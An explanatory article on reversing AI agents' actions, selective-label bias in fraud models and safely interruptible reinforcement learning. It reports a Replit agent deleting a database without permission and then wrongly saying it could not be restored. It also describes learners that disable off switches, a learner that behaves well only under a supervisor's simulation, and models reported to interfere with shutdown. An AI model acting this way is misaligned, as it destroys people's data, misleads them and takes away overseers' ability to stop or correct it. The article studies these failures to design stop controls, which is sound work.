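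Several products are now designed to undo an agent's actions. Rubrik, a backup and security company, announced Agent Rewind in August 2025. Blocks and Files' *Rubrik adds rogue AI agent action rewind protection* reports that Agent Rewind can reverse changes to files, databases, configurations and code repositories. It keeps a record of what each agent did and copies of the data from before the changes. The article notes that it can reverse only changes it has recorded, made by agents it can observe.

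Rubrik's own head of AI, Devvret Rishi, said in IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* that bank transfers and actions "outside of your four walls of control" are harder to undo. Even within an organisation's own systems, restoring an earlier copy of a database can erase correct entries staff have made since.

In July 2025, an agent from the software company Replit deleted the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin's database without permission. According to Replit, the agent then told him, wrongly, that he couldn't restore it. The company recovered the database from checkpoints. Operators should therefore check their backups themselves instead of asking the agent that caused the damage.

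Avinash Rajeev of the consultancy PwC recommends leaving critical steps to an ordinary script, which can save an "undo file" with the original state or the exact reverse operation. Operators can use this file to restore a disabled account or a changed setting, but they have to stop a payment or a message before it is sent. If the fraud service holds every refund for 30 minutes and the operators notice the faulty agent after 20, they can cancel all 300 refunds. The service can't hold card payments this way because the customer is waiting at the till.

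## How interruptions change what a system learns

Stopping a system changes the data it receives afterwards and, if it learns from rewards, can also change which actions look worthwhile to it.

### Payments with no known outcome

When the fraud service declines a payment, nobody finds out whether the payment was honest. If the service approves it, a fraud report either follows or doesn't. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) uses the term "selective labels" when an earlier decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe. Medical researchers have long studied a similar problem, because doctors confirm a diagnosis only in the patients they choose to test.

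A common shortcut is to count every declined case as fraud when training the next model. Pombal, Saleiro and colleagues (2022), in *Prisoners of Their Own Devices*, tested this on more than 500,000 applications for accounts at a large bank. They trained models in four rounds, moving forward a month each time, and labelled as fraud everything that earlier models had flagged. They set each model to flag 5% of honest applicants in the validation data. Measured against the true labels, the share of honest applicants flagged roughly tripled between the first and last rounds and reached 30% for older applicants. The rate in the validation data was still 5% because that data contained the same false labels.

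Even a very capable model can report a misleading score if it learns from such labels. In a simulated task from *Argo-Bench* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had to find couriers who stole orders. It counted couriers as thieves if a risk engine had deactivated them or staff had confirmed a theft. Its model scored 0.932 on later data, meaning it ranked a random "thief" above a random "honest" courier 93% of the time. But the score mostly measures agreement with past decisions. Astra used the labels recommended in the prompt and described them as proxies in its notes.

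### Marking, excluding and reweighting records

While a fallback is active, the records reflect its decisions. Suppose a fault forces the fraud service to approve every payment for an hour. The frauds that get through rise from 60 to 300, so merchants report five times as many as usual. A program that learns from those reports would tighten the merchants' thresholds, even though the service didn't use them during that hour.

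Each record should therefore state whether the model, a rule, the fallback or a person made the decision, and what the model would have decided. This information has to stay with the payment because reliable fraud labels arrive weeks or months later, according to *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026). A fraud report that arrives in September may concern a payment that the fallback approved in July.

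The operators can then exclude that hour from the threshold program's data. They should keep it for the fraud model, because it contains the outcomes of payments that the service would normally have declined.

Excluding records can also distort the data. *SR-Fraud* (2026) lists the confirmed frauds in nine weeks of payments from a working service. Each of the first seven weeks had between 38 and 90, and the eighth had 235. If operators had run a fallback throughout the eighth week and later deleted that week's records, they would have lost 29% of the frauds in the period. Operators use fallbacks when something unusual is happening, so the records they delete are rarely typical.

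Reweighting keeps the records but makes some count more than others:

weight = 1 ÷ probability of observing the outcome

The bad 14:00 rule matched 3,000 honest payments before the operators withdrew it. If the service had let a random 2% of matching payments through, it would have recorded the outcomes of about 60 honest payments. Each would count 50 times in training, so that together they represented all 3,000.

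If the rule declines every matching payment, the probability is zero and no weight can replace the missing outcomes. In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018), De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova explain that standard corrections for biased samples often fail with selective labels, even when nothing relevant is missing from the records. They suggest using cases where experts decide consistently. The fraud service, for example, could treat a payment as fraud if analysts almost always decline similar ones. This would supply the missing outcomes, but it would also preserve any mistake the analysts share.

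Random checks provide better evidence. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) recommends that insurers choose claims to investigate partly at random, with suspicious claims more likely to be chosen, because checking only the most suspicious ones can teach a model the wrong pattern. Randomly approving payments is more expensive. If the service approved 1% of the frauds it normally catches, about 2.4 more would get through each hour, at a cost of €480. Staff could instead call a random sample of customers whose payments the service declined.

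### What a frozen learner misses

Pausing a fraud model's learning does little harm at first, but the harm grows as criminals change their methods. Pombal and colleagues simulated such a change by adding two artificial features that made fraud in one group easy to detect during training but were useless in the test period. The models had relied on these features and made little use of other helpful patterns in the data. Those that would have performed best without the change no longer did so after it. The researchers chose the size of the change, so the experiment doesn't show how quickly a real model becomes outdated.

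Suppose that with each week the fraud service stays frozen, new methods get four more frauds an hour past it. The freeze costs €800 an hour after one week and €3,200 an hour after four. Every freeze therefore needs a review deadline.

Training a separate copy in the meantime helps, but the copy gets outcome data only for payments that the frozen version approved. The daily limit of 0.02 on threshold changes also slows the return to normal afterwards.

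### How a stop changes the value of an action

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and receives a numerical reward after each one. Over many attempts, it learns which actions lead to the most total reward.

Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) studies how repeated stops affect what a system learns. It describes a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors or get a larger reward by fetching boxes from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside. The robot may learn to stay indoors, although its owners would prefer it to fetch boxes.

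Whether this happens depends on how the robot updates its estimates. Q-learning and SARSA, two standard methods, both store a value Q(s, a) for taking action a in situation s. After each step, they update it as follows.

Q-learning: Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) × Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)]

SARSA: Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) × Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × Q(s′, a′)]

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next situation, and α sets how far one experience moves the estimate. The discount γ makes later rewards count for less. In Q-learning, "max" means the highest value among the actions available next. In SARSA, a′ is the action the robot actually takes next.

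Suppose a delivery robot chooses between two routes, with no discounting (γ = 1). Route B always pays 6. Route A leads to a gate, where the robot can continue and earn 10 or halt and earn 0. The robot would always continue, but on half its trips an operator forces it to halt.

Both methods learn that continuing from the gate is worth 10 and halting is worth 0, but they assign different values to setting out on route A.

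| Trip on route A | Q-learning moves the value towards | SARSA moves the value towards |
|---|---|---|
| The robot continues | 10 | 10 |
| The operator stops it | 10 | 0 |
| Long-run value of A | 10 | 5 |
| Route chosen | A | B |

Q-learning uses the best action available at the gate, even when the operator has forced a different one. SARSA uses the forced action, so its value for A settles at the average of 10 and 0.

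Choosing route B does no harm, but the same calculation can lead the robot to disable the stop button. Suppose disabling it reduces the reward by 1 and lets the robot complete route A for a total of 9. With SARSA, the robot disables the button because 9 is better than either 5 or 6. With Q-learning, the robot already values route A at 10, so disabling the button would only lose reward.

SARSA's estimate is correct while the stops continue, because route A then yields an average of 5. Q-learning suits operators who regard the stops as separate from the task. Operators who stop the robot because the route itself is dangerous may want it to learn from the stops. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026) mentions methods that use human overrides as training examples.

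The example works only if the stop is a forced action at a later step. If engineers instead recorded each stopped trip as a reward of 0 for choosing route A, Q-learning would also value the route at 5.

### The conditions and Safe-Sarsa

Orseau and Armstrong call a learner safely interruptible if, despite repeated stops, it comes to act as well as it would if nobody were ever going to stop it again. They prove this for Q-learning under these conditions:

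- The number of situations is finite, and the robot can get from any one to any other.
- Rewards stay within fixed limits.
- The learning rate α shrinks over time, but slowly enough for the robot to keep correcting its estimates.
- The robot tries every action in every situation infinitely often, while its own random experiments become rarer and rarer.

Stops can break the last condition. If the operator always halts the robot at the gate, it never finds out what continuing is worth. The paper therefore has the robot ignore some stop commands at random, with the chance of obeying rising towards 1. One permitted schedule is

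chance of obeying = 1 − c ÷ √(number of visits to this situation)

where c is a constant between 0 and 1. With c at 1, a robot that has visited the gate 10,000 times still ignores 1% of the stop commands there. A smaller c reduces this but also gives the robot fewer chances to explore.

That is a serious drawback for a kill switch, which should work every time. Operators can enforce every stop, but then the proof no longer guarantees that the robot learns the best behaviour. They could instead finish training first and deploy a robot that no longer learns. Orseau and Armstrong point out that the difficulty arises when a system must keep learning while people interrupt it, as adaptive systems must.

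SARSA needs only a small change to be safely interruptible under the same conditions, and the paper calls the modified version Safe-Sarsa. When an operator forces an action, Safe-Sarsa updates using an action drawn from the policy the robot would follow without the stop. At the gate, that policy eventually almost always chooses to continue, so the value of route A approaches 10.

### What the result does not cover

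The proof for Q-learning applies to a program that stores a separate value for every situation and action. It doesn't cover a system that plans ahead with a model of the world. If that model includes the operator, the system could predict that the operator will stop half its trips on route A and look for a way to prevent the stops. Orseau and Armstrong prove a weaker result for an idealised planner, but no computer could run that planner.

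They leave open whether policy-search methods, which adjust behaviour directly, can easily be made safe in this sense. Scheduled stops may need a different solution, because a robot that expects to be switched off at 2 a.m. should finish or secure its work first. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes that interrupting individual agents may change the joint behaviour the group learns.

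*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) compares four learning methods in small simulated worlds. In one, a robot can disable its off switch on the way to a goal. In another, it can drink whisky, which gives a small reward but then makes many of its moves random. The whisky represents damage that a robot does to itself.

| Method | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
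|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa, which uses the Safe-Sarsa update | No | Yes |
| Ordinary SARSA | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | No |

The methods that ignored stops also ignored the damage, because in both cases something had replaced the robot's chosen action. Engineers can avoid this by changing what they record in the training data. They record the action the robot was forced to take when it is stopped, but the action it chose when it is damaged, so that the bad result counts against that choice. The table shows typical results, but some runs of Virtual Sarsa switched between strategies.

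Evolution strategies vary the whole program and keep the versions that earn the most reward, so they can learn to get round oversight. In a third test, a supervisor simulated the robot's behaviour in advance and stopped the robot if it exploited a flaw in the reward. Evolution strategies produced a robot that behaved well in the simulation and exploited the flaw in reality. Q-learning produced a robot that tried to exploit the flaw in both, so the supervisor kept catching it. The Q-learning robot earned less reward, but its behaviour made the flaw obvious.

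### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses when a robot that can reason about its operator would leave its off switch alone. Suppose a robot works for a person's benefit and thinks a planned action is equally likely to be worth 10 or −20 to her. Acting at once is worth −5 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If it waits for her decision and she allows only good actions, the average is 5, so waiting is best. The robot has a reason to wait because it is uncertain and she has good judgement, but that reason can disappear if it is too confident or she often makes mistakes. Carey (2017) objects in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that a programming error can make the robot confidently wrong about what she values, so it ignores her instruction to stop. This is a strong objection, because people need an off switch most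 when other parts of the design have failed.

Private information can also weaken the incentive. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an assistant has to delete a user's files. Only the assistant knows which operating system the deletion program suits, and only the user knows which system she has. Always asking her first gives an average payoff of 1. The best strategy, which includes running the less risky type of program without asking, gives 1.75.

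Researchers have also reported experiments in which language models interfered with attempts to shut them down.

Carey wants shutdown to depend on one small, verified component rather than on the robot's whole understanding of human values. In his examples, even this approach fails if the robot can avoid situations where the button works. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly advises developers to build stop controls outside an agent's reasoning, where the agent can't tamper with them. The fraud service's payment system can provide such a control by rejecting a stopped agent's refund requests, whatever the agent has learned.
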